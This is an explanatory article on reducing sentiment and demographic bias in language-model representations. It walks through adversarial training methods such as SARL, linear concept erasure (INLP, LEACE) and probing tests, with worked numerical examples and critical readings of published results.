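Adversarial training changes the vectors inside a model until a second network can no longer predict some unwanted information from them. To use it against sentiment bias, researchers need a label for the sentiment they want to remove from each word, which a sentiment lexicon can supply. Wang and colleagues built such a method to correct mistakes like the one in the candlelight sentence.

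### Training a model to hide information

The usual set-up has three parts. An encoder, such as RoBERTa, turns text into vectors. A classifier uses the vectors for the main task. A discriminator, usually a small network, uses the same vectors to predict the information the developers want to remove, such as the gender of the person a text describes.

Training lowers a network's loss, which is typically −log of the probability it gives to the correct answer. The discriminator learns to lower its own loss, L_dis. The encoder and classifier learn to lower

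L_task − λ·L_dis,

where L_task is the classifier's loss. Because of the minus sign, the encoder gains when the classifier is right and the discriminator is wrong. The number λ sets how much the second goal counts.

The discriminator has to keep learning throughout training, because a fixed discriminator would detect sentiment information only in the form it had already learned. The encoder could then lower its loss by storing the same information in another form.

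The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014, in which one network produces artificial examples and another learns to tell them from real ones. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) applied it to reducing bias. According to *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings* (2021), the extra training goal forces a network to look for a solution that doesn't rely on the protected characteristic.

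A high discriminator loss doesn't necessarily mean that the vectors have lost their sentiment information. A discriminator that labels every positive word negative and every negative word positive has a very high loss, but the vectors still contain all the information, and swapping the labels would recover it. Further training of the discriminator should correct this. Developers can also train the encoder to make the discriminator predict one fixed, uninformative label, and for sentiment the obvious choice is "neutral".

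### Identity terms in word vectors

*Reducing sentiment polarity for demographic attributes in word embeddings using adversarial learning* (Sweeney and Najafian, 2020) is an early example of adversarial training against sentiment bias. Its method changes the word vectors to reduce the negative associations of nationalities and religions, which Sweeney and Najafian's earlier metric, RNSB, only measured.

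In the MIT lecture *Identifying and Mitigating Unintended Demographic Bias in Machine Learning for NLP*, Nakeshimana explains that adversarial training aims to move the vectors for words like "American", "Mexican" and "German" to a neutral point between positive and negative words without distorting the rest of their meaning. If the rest of the meaning didn't have to be preserved, replacing every vector with zeros would be enough to remove the sentiment.

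Sweeney and Najafian tested the corrected vectors in a classifier that detects toxic comments. They used template sentences that differed only in the identity term, and measured how well the classifier separated toxic from non-toxic sentences for each term. In a fair system, the results would be similar for every term and stable from one training run to the next. Nakeshimana reports better results with the corrected vectors. Sweeney's master's thesis covering the same research, *Understanding and mitigating unintended demographic bias in machine learning systems* (2019), reports substantial improvements in fairness from its techniques in general.

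Fairer toxicity detection is only weak evidence of less sentiment bias, though, because the two had little relation in Katô and Miyao's hate speech experiment.

Static vectors are also easier to correct than a Transformer, because each word has a single vector and a correction to it applies everywhere the word appears. With RoBERTa, developers have to change the network that computes the vectors.

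### From an aspect term to a vector and a label

Wang and colleagues' method, Span-based Anti-bias aspect Representation Learning (SARL), fine-tunes RoBERTa to label the sentiment towards an aspect term as positive, neutral or negative.

Many earlier classifiers took the sentence and one aspect term as a pair, and so had to process the sentence again for each term. SARL processes the sentence once, which gives a vector h for every word. It then builds a vector for each aspect term from three parts:

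c = [h_first; h_last; h_pool].

The first two parts are the vectors for the term's first and last words. The third is a weighted average of the vectors for all its words, with weights that the model learns. For "quality of the meat", the parts are the vector for "quality", the vector for "meat", and the weighted average of all four words' vectors. For a one-word term like "music", all three parts are the same.

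Like any contextual representation, c mixes the term's usual associations with the effect of the sentence, so SARL also needs a label for the associations alone. Wang and colleagues look up each aspect term in SentiWordNet and assign it a positive, neutral or negative prior polarity. For example, they treat "music" as having a positive prior. They don't explain how they reduce the scores for a word's several senses to one label, or how they handle terms missing from the lexicon.

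### "Music" in one training step

The discriminator takes c and gives a probability p for each of the three possible priors. Two losses use these probabilities:

L_dis = −log p(prior polarity in SentiWordNet)

L_adv = −log p(neutral).

L_dis trains only the discriminator, which learns to predict the lexicon's label from the term's vector. L_adv trains only RoBERTa and the weights for averaging a term's words, so that the discriminator predicts "neutral" from the vector. For a term with a neutral prior, both losses are lower when the discriminator predicts "neutral", so the two networks have opposing objectives only for terms with a positive or negative prior.

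Suppose a training batch contains "There's candlelight and music", where the human label for "music" is neutral. The discriminator assigns probabilities of 0.70 to positive, 0.25 to neutral and 0.05 to negative. Using natural logarithms, L_dis is −log 0.70 = 0.36 and L_adv is −log 0.25 = 1.39.

For this kind of loss, the negative gradient with respect to each label's score equals the target minus the label's current probability. The target is 1 for the desired label and 0 for the others.

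| | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator's probability | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Push from L_dis | +0.30 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Push from L_adv | −0.70 | +0.75 | −0.05 |

L_dis updates the discriminator so that it would classify the same vector as "positive" with more confidence. L_adv leaves the discriminator unchanged and updates RoBERTa, which changes how the network computes the vector for "music". The next time the word appears, the discriminator's prediction for its vector should be slightly closer to neutral.

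The full loss for everything except the discriminator is

L = L_sc + β·L_adv + γ·L_kl.

L_sc is the ordinary loss for sentiment classification, and L_kl helps the model recognise opinion terms. Wang and colleagues set γ to 1 and β to 0.05 or 0.1, depending on the dataset. Another setting controls the ratio of discriminator training to the rest of the training, and was between 0.1 and 1/3 for the laptop and restaurant reviews.

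Setting β to 0.1 shrinks the adversarial push towards neutral in the example from 0.75 to 0.075. If the main classifier gives "neutral" a probability of 0.30, L_sc pushes the neutral score up by 0.70, more than nine times as strongly. The adversary seems almost unnecessary here, because training on the human label already pushes the classifier towards the right answer.

L_adv has more effect in sentences like "The music was lovely", where a model trained with L_sc alone could rely on the pleasant associations of "music" as a shortcut. L_adv discourages this every time the word appears as an aspect term, whatever the human label.

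### Why the model must look for an opinion term

The adversarial loss doesn't distinguish between sources of sentiment in a vector. In "The music was lovely", the discriminator can predict a positive prior from what RoBERTa stores about "music" or from the effect of "lovely", since people often use positive words about things with positive priors. Pushing the vector towards neutral may therefore suppress both, leaving the classifier without the evidence it needs for the correct label.

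The second half of SARL supplies that evidence from elsewhere in the sentence. It first lists the candidates for the opinion term, which are all the sequences of words, up to a maximum length, that don't overlap with the aspect term. In "The music was lovely", the candidates for the aspect term "music" are "The", "was", "lovely" and "was lovely".

Each candidate o receives a sentiment score r_o, the estimated probability that it expresses positive or negative sentiment. SARL learns to imitate another classifier, which was trained on phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and L_kl measures the difference between their predictions. This training doesn't require anyone to label opinion terms.

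Each candidate also receives an alignment weight a_o, which estimates whether it refers to this particular aspect term. The model computes it from the two vectors and the distance between the words in the sentence's grammatical structure, and the weights of all candidates add up to 1. The final score is

f_o = a_o · r_o.

A candidate therefore needs to express sentiment and refer to the right target. In "The food is tasty, but the service is terrible", "terrible" has a high sentiment score but should have a low alignment weight for "food".

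Many neutral aspect terms have no opinion term, so SARL includes a "dummy" candidate, which stands for the absence of one. With m real candidates, its score is

f_dummy = (1/m) · Σ_o a_o · (1 − r_o).

The dummy scores highly when the candidates with the most alignment weight are neutral. The sentence "There's candlelight and music" has six candidates for "music". If each has an alignment weight of 1/6 and a sentiment score of 0.1, each scores 0.017 and the dummy scores 0.15.

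The model sums the candidates' vectors, weighted by their scores, using the aspect term's own vector c for the dummy. It then mixes the sum with c in learned proportions, and the classifier labels the mixture. If the dummy gets most of the weight, the classifier works almost entirely from c, so a positive association left in c could produce the original mistake. The adversary and the search for opinion terms therefore depend on each other.

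In the candlelight sentence, "candlelight" is a candidate opinion term for "music", and the adversary doesn't fully address its pleasant associations. If "candlelight" had half the alignment weight and a sentiment score of 0.5, it would score 0.25, while the dummy would score only about 0.12 if the other candidates stayed at 0.1. The classifier might then label "music" positive because of the word "candlelight".

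### How much information does the adversary remove?

Wang and colleagues used one dataset of laptop reviews, three of restaurant reviews and one of tweets. In most of these, they found a positive or negative prior for nearly half of the aspect terms. To check whether the adversary hid these priors, they trained a version of SARL without it and added a detector with the same design as the discriminator. The detector predicted "neutral" for 69.64% of aspect terms, compared with 98.75% in the full model.

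A detector that recovered every prior would predict "neutral" for about 50% of the terms, because that is the share whose prior is neutral. One that recovered nothing would do best by predicting "neutral", the most common answer, for 100% of them. These percentages therefore suggest that the network could recover many of the priors from the vectors trained without the adversary but very few from the full model's vectors, though a newly trained probe might find more.

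To test whether the competition with the discriminator mattered, Wang and colleagues also dropped L_dis and used L_adv to train both the discriminator and the encoder to produce "neutral". The scores were clearly lower than the full model's. The discriminator could meet that goal by always predicting "neutral" regardless of the vector, in which case L_adv would not change RoBERTa. The result is also evidence against the idea that SARL improves merely because an extra loss term uses the neutral label.

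### How many errors does it prevent?

Wang and colleagues counted errors that stored sentiment might explain, such as a positive prediction for "music" when the human label was neutral. They took the aspect terms whose prior was positive or negative and differed from the human label, then counted how often the model predicted the prior.

On 2014 restaurant reviews, a plain RoBERTa classifier made 24 such errors and SARL made 14. The count fell from 12 to 8 on tweets and from 6 to 4 on 2016 restaurant reviews. The counts for 2015 restaurant reviews were 18 and 20, too close to mean much. On laptop reviews, the plain classifier made 8 and SARL made 9. Across all five datasets, the total fell from roughly 70 to 55.

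These counts are small and don't establish a cause. A model might label "music" positive because of a nearby word of praise, and the error would still count as matching the prior. A counterfactual test would be better evidence.

Wang and colleagues also tested SARL with parts removed. The table gives accuracy and macro F1 (the average F1 over the three labels) for the larger version of RoBERTa.

| Version | Laptops: accuracy | Laptops: F1 | Restaurants 2014: accuracy | Restaurants 2014: F1 |
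|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SARL | 85.74 | 82.97 | 90.45 | 85.34 |
| Without the adversary | 83.70 | 80.55 | 89.46 | 82.16 |
| Without the search for opinion terms | 84.64 | 81.75 | 89.28 | 83.51 |
| Without either | 83.86 | 80.53 | 89.02 | 82.59 |

Removing the adversary lowers accuracy by 2.0 points on laptops (about 13 of the 638 aspect terms in the test set) and by 1.0 point on restaurants (about 11 of 1,120). Macro F1 on restaurants falls more than accuracy, by 3.2 points. Macro F1 weights all labels equally, so the adversary probably helps most with neutral or negative terms, which are less common in these reviews.

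The table also supports the claim that the two halves depend on each other. Adding only the search for opinion terms changes accuracy by −0.2 points on laptops and +0.4 on restaurants, and adding only the adversary gives +0.8 and +0.3. Adding both gives +1.9 and +1.4, more than the separate gains combined. (Wang and colleagues write that the version without the adversary scores slightly higher than the version without either part, but this is true of only two of the four figures.)

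The adversary appears to improve accuracy more on laptop reviews than on restaurant reviews, yet on laptop reviews SARL makes no fewer of the errors it was designed to prevent. Wang and colleagues suggest that laptop terms such as "screen" and "size" carry little sentiment, which makes SentiWordNet's labels for them noisier. Noisy labels could explain the unchanged error count, because a count based on them would miss real cases of bias. They don't explain why training against them would raise accuracy by two points. The adversary may help in some way unrelated to the priors, for example by forcing the classifier to rely more on the rest of the sentence, or the difference may be partly due to chance.

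SARL's advantage of a dozen aspect terms may be luck, because its published scores are the best of ten training runs. The paper gives no averages and doesn't show how much the runs varied. Wang and colleagues also reserved no training examples for choosing settings, which is common on these benchmarks, so they may have chosen settings that happened to suit the test sets. With the smaller RoBERTa, SARL beat other methods using the same encoder by an average of 1 point, but Wang and colleagues took those methods' scores from other papers. Someone would have to repeat the runs and compare average scores before anyone could rely on the advantage.

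### Does the model find the right opinion terms?

SARL's highest-scoring candidate exactly matched an annotated opinion term for 42% of aspect terms in laptop reviews and 49% in restaurant reviews. The top three candidates included a match for 61% and 76%. These are good results for a model trained without labelled opinion terms. An earlier approach, which derived opinion words from the grammatical structure implicit in a fine-tuned model, scored 9% and 11%. Without the imitated phrase classifier, SARL's exact matches fell to 16% and 19%.

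Recognizing that an aspect term has no opinion term is harder. The annotated test sets include 112 such neutral aspect terms for laptops and 137 for restaurants. SARL ranked the dummy first for 34 of the laptop terms (30%) and 63 of the restaurant terms (46%). Wang and colleagues consider this adequate, but their figures contradict their claim elsewhere that the dummy "always ranks first" for such terms.

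The formula may be part of the problem, because it divides the dummy's score by the number of candidates, so the score shrinks as sentences get longer. In a sentence with 100 candidates, a candidate with nearly all the alignment weight would outrank the dummy with a sentiment score of just 0.02. The model could still reach the right label, since a nearly neutral candidate contributes little sentiment, but the dummy's rank would then be a poor explanation of the result.

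In "Desserts include flan and sopaipillas", the plain classifier labelled "flan" positive, while SARL ranked the dummy first and labelled "flan" neutral. In "How is this place still open?", the plain classifier labelled "place" positive. SARL correctly labelled it negative but chose "open" as the opinion term, which is an incomplete explanation because "open" isn't negative by itself and the criticism lies in the question as a whole.

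### The errors that remain

Wang and colleagues examined all of SARL's errors on the 2014 restaurant reviews, which would be about 107 of the 1,120 aspect terms at the reported accuracy. They attribute up to 66% of the errors to neutral aspect terms affected by opinion words that refer to something else. In one review, the sauce is "excellent (very fresh)" and comes "with dabs of real mozzarella". The annotators labelled the mozzarella neutral, but SARL labelled it positive and chose "excellent" as its opinion term.

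The model attached a real expression of praise to the wrong food, so stored sentiment isn't needed to explain this mistake. Annotators might also disagree about the label, because "real mozzarella" sounds like mild approval. Improving the alignment weights would probably prevent more of the remaining errors than a stronger adversary would.

Avoiding another 23% of the errors requires common sense or information missing from the sentence, such as knowing that diners resent an automatic gratuity. One reviewer wrote that the quality of the meat "was on par with your local grocery store". The annotators labelled this negative, but the plain classifier labelled it positive and SARL neutral. A reader has to know that people expect better meat from a restaurant than from a shop. Removing the prior polarity of "quality" prevented the positive label but didn't supply that knowledge. For some words,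 the prior polarity is also legitimate evidence of sentiment.

### The limits of a lexicon as a target

The adversary can remove only the sentiment that its labels describe. SentiWordNet scores each sense of a word separately, but SARL gives each aspect term one prior sentiment regardless of the sentence, so "service" has the same label whether it means a waiter's work, military service or a serve in tennis. If that label comes from the wrong sense, the discriminator learns to predict sentiment that the word doesn't carry in a restaurant review.

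A word's label in the lexicon can also differ from the sentiment the model has learned for it. Garg and colleagues found biases in RoBERTa for words like "cheese" and "December", which their lexicon listed as neutral. When the label is neutral, L_dis and L_adv both train towards "neutral", so there is little pressure to remove the association from the word's vector. The discriminator might still detect some of it, having learned from other words how negative sentiment is encoded, but its training would then teach it to ignore that evidence in "cheese". The words in that study are therefore the ones a lexicon-based adversary is most likely to miss.

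A sentiment lexicon has no useful prior score for most names, such as Amanda, Latisha or the name of a new restaurant. If developers label missing names as neutral, the adversary's labels contain no information about which names the model associates with positive sentiment. Developers could use the model's measured associations as labels, but they would then be training against the model's own sentiment instead of a lexicon.

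New events can change a word's associations faster than editors can update a sentiment lexicon. Mowery (2021), in *Contrastive Clustering*, studied Reddit comments about COVID-19, in which "hydroxychloroquine" had suddenly become controversial. Software identified 1,339 words and other tokens closely associated with anger or negative sentiment in the comments. Annotators judged that only 209 of them expressed anger or negative sentiment. Another 318, including "quarantine", "virus" and the names of public figures, were typical targets of these feelings, and the rest were irrelevant or ambiguous. A classifier trained on comments like these can learn to label a neutral statement about quarantine as angry, and a general sentiment lexicon won't include many of the words that cause such errors.

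### An adversary for topics

In *Neural Contrastive Clustering*, Mowery (2022) replaced the word list with topics. Mowery reasoned that words like "mandate" become associated with anger because people argue about the subject. If the vectors contain less information about the subject, the classifier should rely more on words that express anger.

The encoder was a version of RoBERTa for tweets. Mowery trained a classifier on top of it to detect anger in Reddit sentences about COVID-19, and a discriminator to predict whether a sentence had a recognisable topic. The topic labels came from software that groups similar sentences, so nobody had to decide in advance which words were likely to cause bias. Mowery trained the encoder with these labels reversed, which rewarded it when the discriminator misclassified a sentence.

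The annotated data contained 20,043 sentences, of which 3,477 expressed anger. Another 263 did not express anger but could easily look angry to a biased reader. Training with the adversary roughly doubled accuracy on these bias-prone sentences without lowering the classifier's overall F1. However, only a fifth of the data was used for testing, so the improvement was measured on around 50 bias-prone sentences, and a different annotator might have chosen different ones.

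Topics are only a rough substitute for bias. Some topic information helps in understanding what a writer means, so Mowery includes a weight that controls how much of it the training removes. Wang and colleagues' β has a similar role, but SARL's target is narrower because its labels describe the sentiment of particular terms.

### An adversary for gender in generated text

An adversary can also reduce differences in sentiment without sentiment labels. In *Bias Mitigation for Large Language Models using Adversarial Learning*, Ernst, Marton and colleagues (2023) trained BERT to hide gender, then measured whether it completed sentences about women and men with similar sentiment.

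Ernst and colleagues continued BERT's pre-training on the first sentences of online biographies. BERT filled in hidden words as usual, while a discriminator used BERT's internal vectors to predict the gender of the person in the biography. They used gradient reversal to implement the minus sign in the general formula. It flips the sign of the discriminator's training signal before it reaches BERT, so the signal trains BERT to make gender harder to predict.

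The training used at most 7.1 million words and took about 18 hours on one modest graphics processor. Afterwards, the researchers discarded the discriminator and used BERT to complete sentence openings from Wikipedia about women and men. VADER classified the sentiment of the completions, and a second classifier measured regard.

The table gives z-scores for the difference between women and men in the share of texts with each rating. A z-score above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level, and lower scores are fairer. The number λ is the weight on hiding gender.

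| Model or text | Negative sentiment | Positive sentiment | Negative regard | Positive regard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 2.81 | 5.43 | 1.43 | 4.20 |
| Continued pre-training only | 3.30 | 2.61 | 0.80 | 4.34 |
| With adversary, λ = 1 | 0.95 | 3.02 | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| With adversary, λ = 3 | 1.46 | 2.25 | 0.22 | 2.30 |
| Original Wikipedia text | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.31 | 3.04 |

The second row separates the effect of the adversary from that of further training on biographies. The first adversarial model used the same amount of data for the same number of passes, but its gender differences were much less significant for negative sentiment and positive regard than those of the model with continued pre-training alone. For positive sentiment, most of the improvement over the original BERT came from the biographies, and the model with λ = 1 did slightly worse than the one without an adversary.

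A z-score measures how clearly a difference stands out from chance, so these figures don't show the size of the sentiment gaps or which gender had the more positive text. The adversary had little effect on the quality of predictions. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next words (lower is better), was 9.78 with λ = 1 and 9.72 with continued pre-training alone.

The Wikipedia text itself differed significantly between genders in negative sentiment and positive regard. A model that hides gender can therefore produce text that differs less between genders than its source does, but that text is not necessarily more accurate.

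Hiding gender has a practical advantage over using a sentiment lexicon, because researchers don't need to know which names or jobs have positive associations. But it can reduce only gender-related differences. It wouldn't correct a positive label for "music", for example, and each additional group would need its own labels and probably its own discriminator.

Ernst and colleagues also tested whether the benefit persisted after fine-tuning for a different task, predicting people's occupations from their biographies. The adversarial models treated women and men more equally than the ordinary versions of BERT, but were less accurate. Part of the lost accuracy came from freezing more of BERT's layers than usual during fine-tuning, which the researchers did to keep the new training from undoing the earlier correction.

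## Does the sentiment really disappear?

Even when adversarial training makes one discriminator fail, a different network might still find a term's prior polarity in the same vectors. To check, researchers freeze the trained encoder and train a new probe, often called an attacker, to recover the information the training was supposed to hide.

### A new attacker recovers the hidden attribute

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this check on tweets. Their encoder, a small recurrent network (an older design than the Transformer), learned to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They took the sentiment labels from emojis, which they then deleted from the text. The researchers used adversarial training to hide the tweeter's race, gender or age.

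For race they had 166,000 training tweets, with labels that earlier researchers had estimated from the users' locations and wording. For gender and age they had 160,000 tweets from a collection covering 436 users. They balanced each set so that guessing would be right half the time.

A new attacker identified race more accurately than the adversary, whose 49.0% accuracy after 50 passes through the sentiment data had made the removal of information about race look complete. The new attacker had the same design and reached 56.0% when trained and tested on the same tweets, and 59.7% on tweets that the encoder had never processed. The table shows the attacker's accuracy in percent for each combination of task and attribute.

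| Main task | Hidden attribute | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| User mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| User mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| User mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over guessing in the first row, but less than a quarter for gender and age. The attacker probably does better than the adversary because it trains on fixed vectors, while the adversary has to follow an encoder that keeps changing. Elazar and Goldberg found that attackers also recovered the attributes from the encoder's training tweets, which rules out the explanation that the encoder had merely memorised how to clean those tweets. Rare words seem to be part of the problem, since the tweets that attackers consistently got right contained rarer words, which the encoder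 had had few chances to correct.

Stronger adversaries helped only somewhat. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten adversaries, or with the weight λ set to 5, the encoder could no longer learn the sentiment task. Enlarging the adversary from 300 hidden units to as many as 8,000 lowered the attacker's accuracy on gender but not on race. When the researchers made race and sentiment correlated in the training data, larger adversaries raised the attacker's accuracy from 60.6% with the standard adversary to as much as 69.4%.

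### What does SARL's 98.75% measure?

The detector that Wang and colleagues used predicted "neutral" for 98.75% of aspect terms with the full model, compared with 69.64% without the adversary. They don't say whether they trained a new detector for the full model or used the discriminator that they had trained RoBERTa to fool. If they used that discriminator, the 98.75% shows only that training achieved its objective, as the adversary's 49.0% did on the tweets.

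The share of neutral predictions also doesn't measure accuracy. If half the terms have a neutral prior, a detector that predicts "neutral" 69.64% of the time could be correct for anywhere from 20% to 80% of them. We therefore don't know how much information the vectors contained before the adversary was applied.

A better test would freeze both versions of SARL and train several new probes on each, including nonlinear ones and ones larger than the original discriminator. It would need three precautions:

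- No aspect term should appear in both the training and the test data. SARL gives "music" the same prior in every sentence, so a probe that has seen the word could recognise it and supply the memorised label, even if the vector contained no sentiment.
- The probes should be scored separately on terms with the same human label. People mostly praise pleasant things, so a probe can guess a positive prior from praise in the sentence.
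- The test should cover the final mixture of vectors that the classifier uses as well as the aspect term's own vector. The adversary acts directly only on the aspect term's vector, but RoBERTa may also carry the associations of "music" into the vectors of nearby words.

### Erasing a direction instead

Linear erasure removes information with a fixed calculation, so there is no contest between two networks. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a version called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It first trains a linear classifier to predict the unwanted attribute. If the classifier's weights form a vector w of length 1, INLP replaces every vector x with

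x − (w·x)w,

which leaves that classifier nothing to work with. A new linear classifier may still find the attribute in another direction, so INLP trains one, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

On GloVe vectors for words with male or female associations, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. A neural network with one hidden layer still recovered the association 85.0% of the time.

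Each round also removes a dimension that may contain useful information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the line between the two groups' means protects against linear classifiers about as well as repeated rounds do, and changes the other relations between words less.

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess, for any convex loss, if and only if every group has the same mean vector. The usual training losses for classifiers are convex. The "if" part holds because a linear predictor's average score for a group equals its score at the group's mean vector, so groups with the same mean get the same average score. With a convex loss, spreading scores around their average can never reduce the average loss, so the predictor would do at least as well by giving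 everything that average score.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the means equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. For two groups whose means differ by δ, it computes

r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ,

where μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each vector has two coordinates. The first is the sentiment a sentence expresses about a term, and the second is the sentiment the model stores with the term. Each is +1 or −1. Half the mentions are of music, which the model stores as positive, and half are of traffic, which it stores as negative. Reviewers praise music 80% of the time and traffic 20% of the time, and otherwise criticise them.

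The mean vector is (0.6, 1) for music and (−0.6, −1) for traffic. Here, LEACE subtracts 0.6 times the second coordinate from the first and sets the second to zero.

| Mention | Share of mentions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music, praised | 40% | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0) |
| Music, criticised | 10% | (−1, 1) | (−1.6, 0) |
| Traffic, praised | 10% | (1, −1) | (1.6, 0) |
| Traffic, criticised | 40% | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0) |

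The mean for music is now 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−1.6) = 0, and the mean for traffic is also 0. A logistic regression trained to tell music from traffic would give both answers a probability of 50% for every vector. But a nonlinear probe could learn that 0.4 and −1.6 mean music while −0.4 and 1.6 mean traffic, and it would always be right.

The theorem is about loss, not accuracy. A rule that labels every value above zero "music" would be right 80% of the time, but a linear probe trained in the usual way wouldn't find it.

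After LEACE, a nonlinear probe can still recover much of what a linear probe cannot. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, applied LEACE to vectors that four image models computed from photographs of faces. They tested 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, and measured how well a probe ranked photographs with an attribute above those without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE and 0.54 to 0.55 on new photographs. Small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90.

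One stronger erasure method, from *Shielded Representations* (2023), replaces INLP's linear classifier with a neural network and uses the network's gradients to decide what to remove. But Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the vectors, unless developers know in detail how the data was generated. A Transformer's later layers are also nonlinear, so they may still be able to use sentiment information that remains after linear erasure at an earlier layer.

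### Removing too much

In the example, erasure also fails in the opposite way, by removing part of the expressed sentiment because it was correlated with the stored sentiment. Reviewers were equally positive about the music and the traffic they praised, but after erasure the praised music has a value of 0.4 and the praised traffic 1.6. In real, noisier data, a linear classifier would then miss some of the praise for pleasant things, which is the most common kind of praise.

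Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed how severe this damage can be. They fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers that made no use of an unwanted attribute, so removing the attribute should have changed nothing. One task was to label the sentiment of tweets, with the author's race as the attribute. Another was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, with the presence of negation words like "never" as the attribute.

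After INLP, accuracy on the contradiction task fell to 50%, no better than guessing, whenever label and attribute were correlated. On the two sets of tweets, it fell below 60%. Accuracy falls because INLP trains a classifier to find the attribute, then removes the features that classifier uses, which can include features of the main task. Kumar and colleagues prove that, when label and attribute are correlated, the classifier can rely partly on main-task features even if the attribute's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

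Stopping INLP early doesn't solve the problem. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the unwanted attribute was sentence length. By the time INLP began to reduce accuracy, changing the length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP started. The projection had mixed the number-word features with the length features.

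Adversarial training had similar problems. It reduced the classifier's use of negation words in the contradiction task but didn't eliminate it, and it made no significant difference on the tweets. When Kumar and colleagues started with a classifier that hardly used negation words, adversarial training made it use them more.

This matters for SARL because its task label and the attribute it removes are both sentiment. Reviewers like music more than traffic, so vectors that accurately represent their opinions will differ on average between the two topics. SARL's adversarial loss also penalizes this legitimate difference.

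### Erasing within each label

In the example, a better method would set the second coordinate to zero and leave the first unchanged. The vectors for music and traffic would still have different means, but they would be identical whenever both terms were praised. The vector would then contain information about a term's prior only through what reviewers expressed about it, which is what correcting sentiment bias requires.

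He and colleagues prove that if the task label and the attribute are associated, no vector can keep a linear signal for the label and have equal means for the attribute's groups both overall and within each label. They chose to equalise the means within each label and adapted LEACE to do so. Ravfogel and colleagues had already used a similar idea in INLP by training each round's classifier on examples with one randomly chosen label.

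He and colleagues tested their method on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which doctors often use to treat one. On the same scale, where 0.5 is chance, a linear classifier's score on the task fell from 0.907 to 0.731 with ordinary LEACE but only to 0.865 with the new version. Neither version hid the tube from nonlinear attackers. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the best attacker still scored about 0.77 with both, down from 0.87 without erasure.

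The figures come from medical images, so they are weak evidence of how much accuracy a sentiment classifier would lose, but the proof applies to any vectors, including RoBERTa's. A sentiment version would need reviews with both a human label and a lexicon label for each aspect term, which SARL's training data already provide. It would also need enough examples of every combination of the two labels, and complaints about pleasant things may be scarce.

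### Hidden information and changed behaviour

A classifier may not use everything that a probe can find in its vectors. *How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) compared gender bias in BERT and three corrected versions, measuring both what a probe could recover and how the output changed. Context-debias retrains BERT so that words like "nurse" have vectors at right angles to words like "she". Sent-debias subtracts a gender direction from the finished vectors. The third version had extra pre-training on text with the gendered words swapped.

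They trained a probe to tell female words from male ones, such as "queen" from "king". They then applied it to stereotyped words like "nurse" and "engineer", which were not in its training data, to test whether the vectors still revealed the stereotype. Separately, they fine-tuned each version to predict people's occupations from their biographies and measured how much the predicted probability changed when they swapped the gendered words.

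| Version of BERT | Probe accuracy on stereotyped words | Probe confidence | Change after swapping gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.051 |
| Context-debias | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.051 |
| Sent-debias | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| Pre-training on swapped text | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.047 |

With Sent-debias, the probe was almost as accurate but far less confident, meaning that its probabilities were on average much closer to 0.5. The stereotype was weaker but still present in the vectors, and Tokpo and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on them could still learn to use it. They conclude that such methods can conceal bias instead of removing it.

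The last column gives a different ranking. Sent-debias left the most information for the probe among the corrected versions, but it nearly eliminated the effect of swapping gender. Context-debias left the least, and the effect of swapping didn't change. (The probe's 0.62 may be close to having no information at all, because about 59% of the distinct stereotyped words are male and always answering "male" could score nearly as well.)

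The two measurements used different vectors, which may explain part of the contrast. The probe examined the vectors of single words, while in the occupation task Sent-debias corrected the vector for the whole text.

Passing the swap test didn't make Sent-debias fair in every respect either. The classifier still recognised women's and men's occupations at different rates, with a gap of 0.132, compared with 0.135 for the original BERT. The swap test can miss this gap because biographies of women and men differ in more than the words on a swap list.

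### Which test matters for which use?

For a finished sentiment classifier, the counterfactual test matters more. If the label stays neutral when "seating" replaces "music", the pleasant associations of "music" do no harm, even if a probe can still detect them. The classifier may even need them to understand a complaint that contains no opinion term. Detecting a word's prior polarity also reveals nothing confidential, since anyone can look it up in SentiWordNet. Wang and colleagues' claim to have eliminated sentiment bias therefore depends more on how SARL labels such sentence pairs than on how a detector scores its vectors, and they didn't report such a test.

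Recoverability matters more when other people will train new classifiers on the vectors. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's vectors for biographies, and an occupation classifier's gap between women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the corrected vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, although no linear probe could detect gender in the data as a whole. This is probably because LEACE had equalised the means for women and men overall but not within each occupation. A company that offers a "debiased" encoder for others to fine-tune should therefore train new classifiers on it and run counterfactual tests on those.

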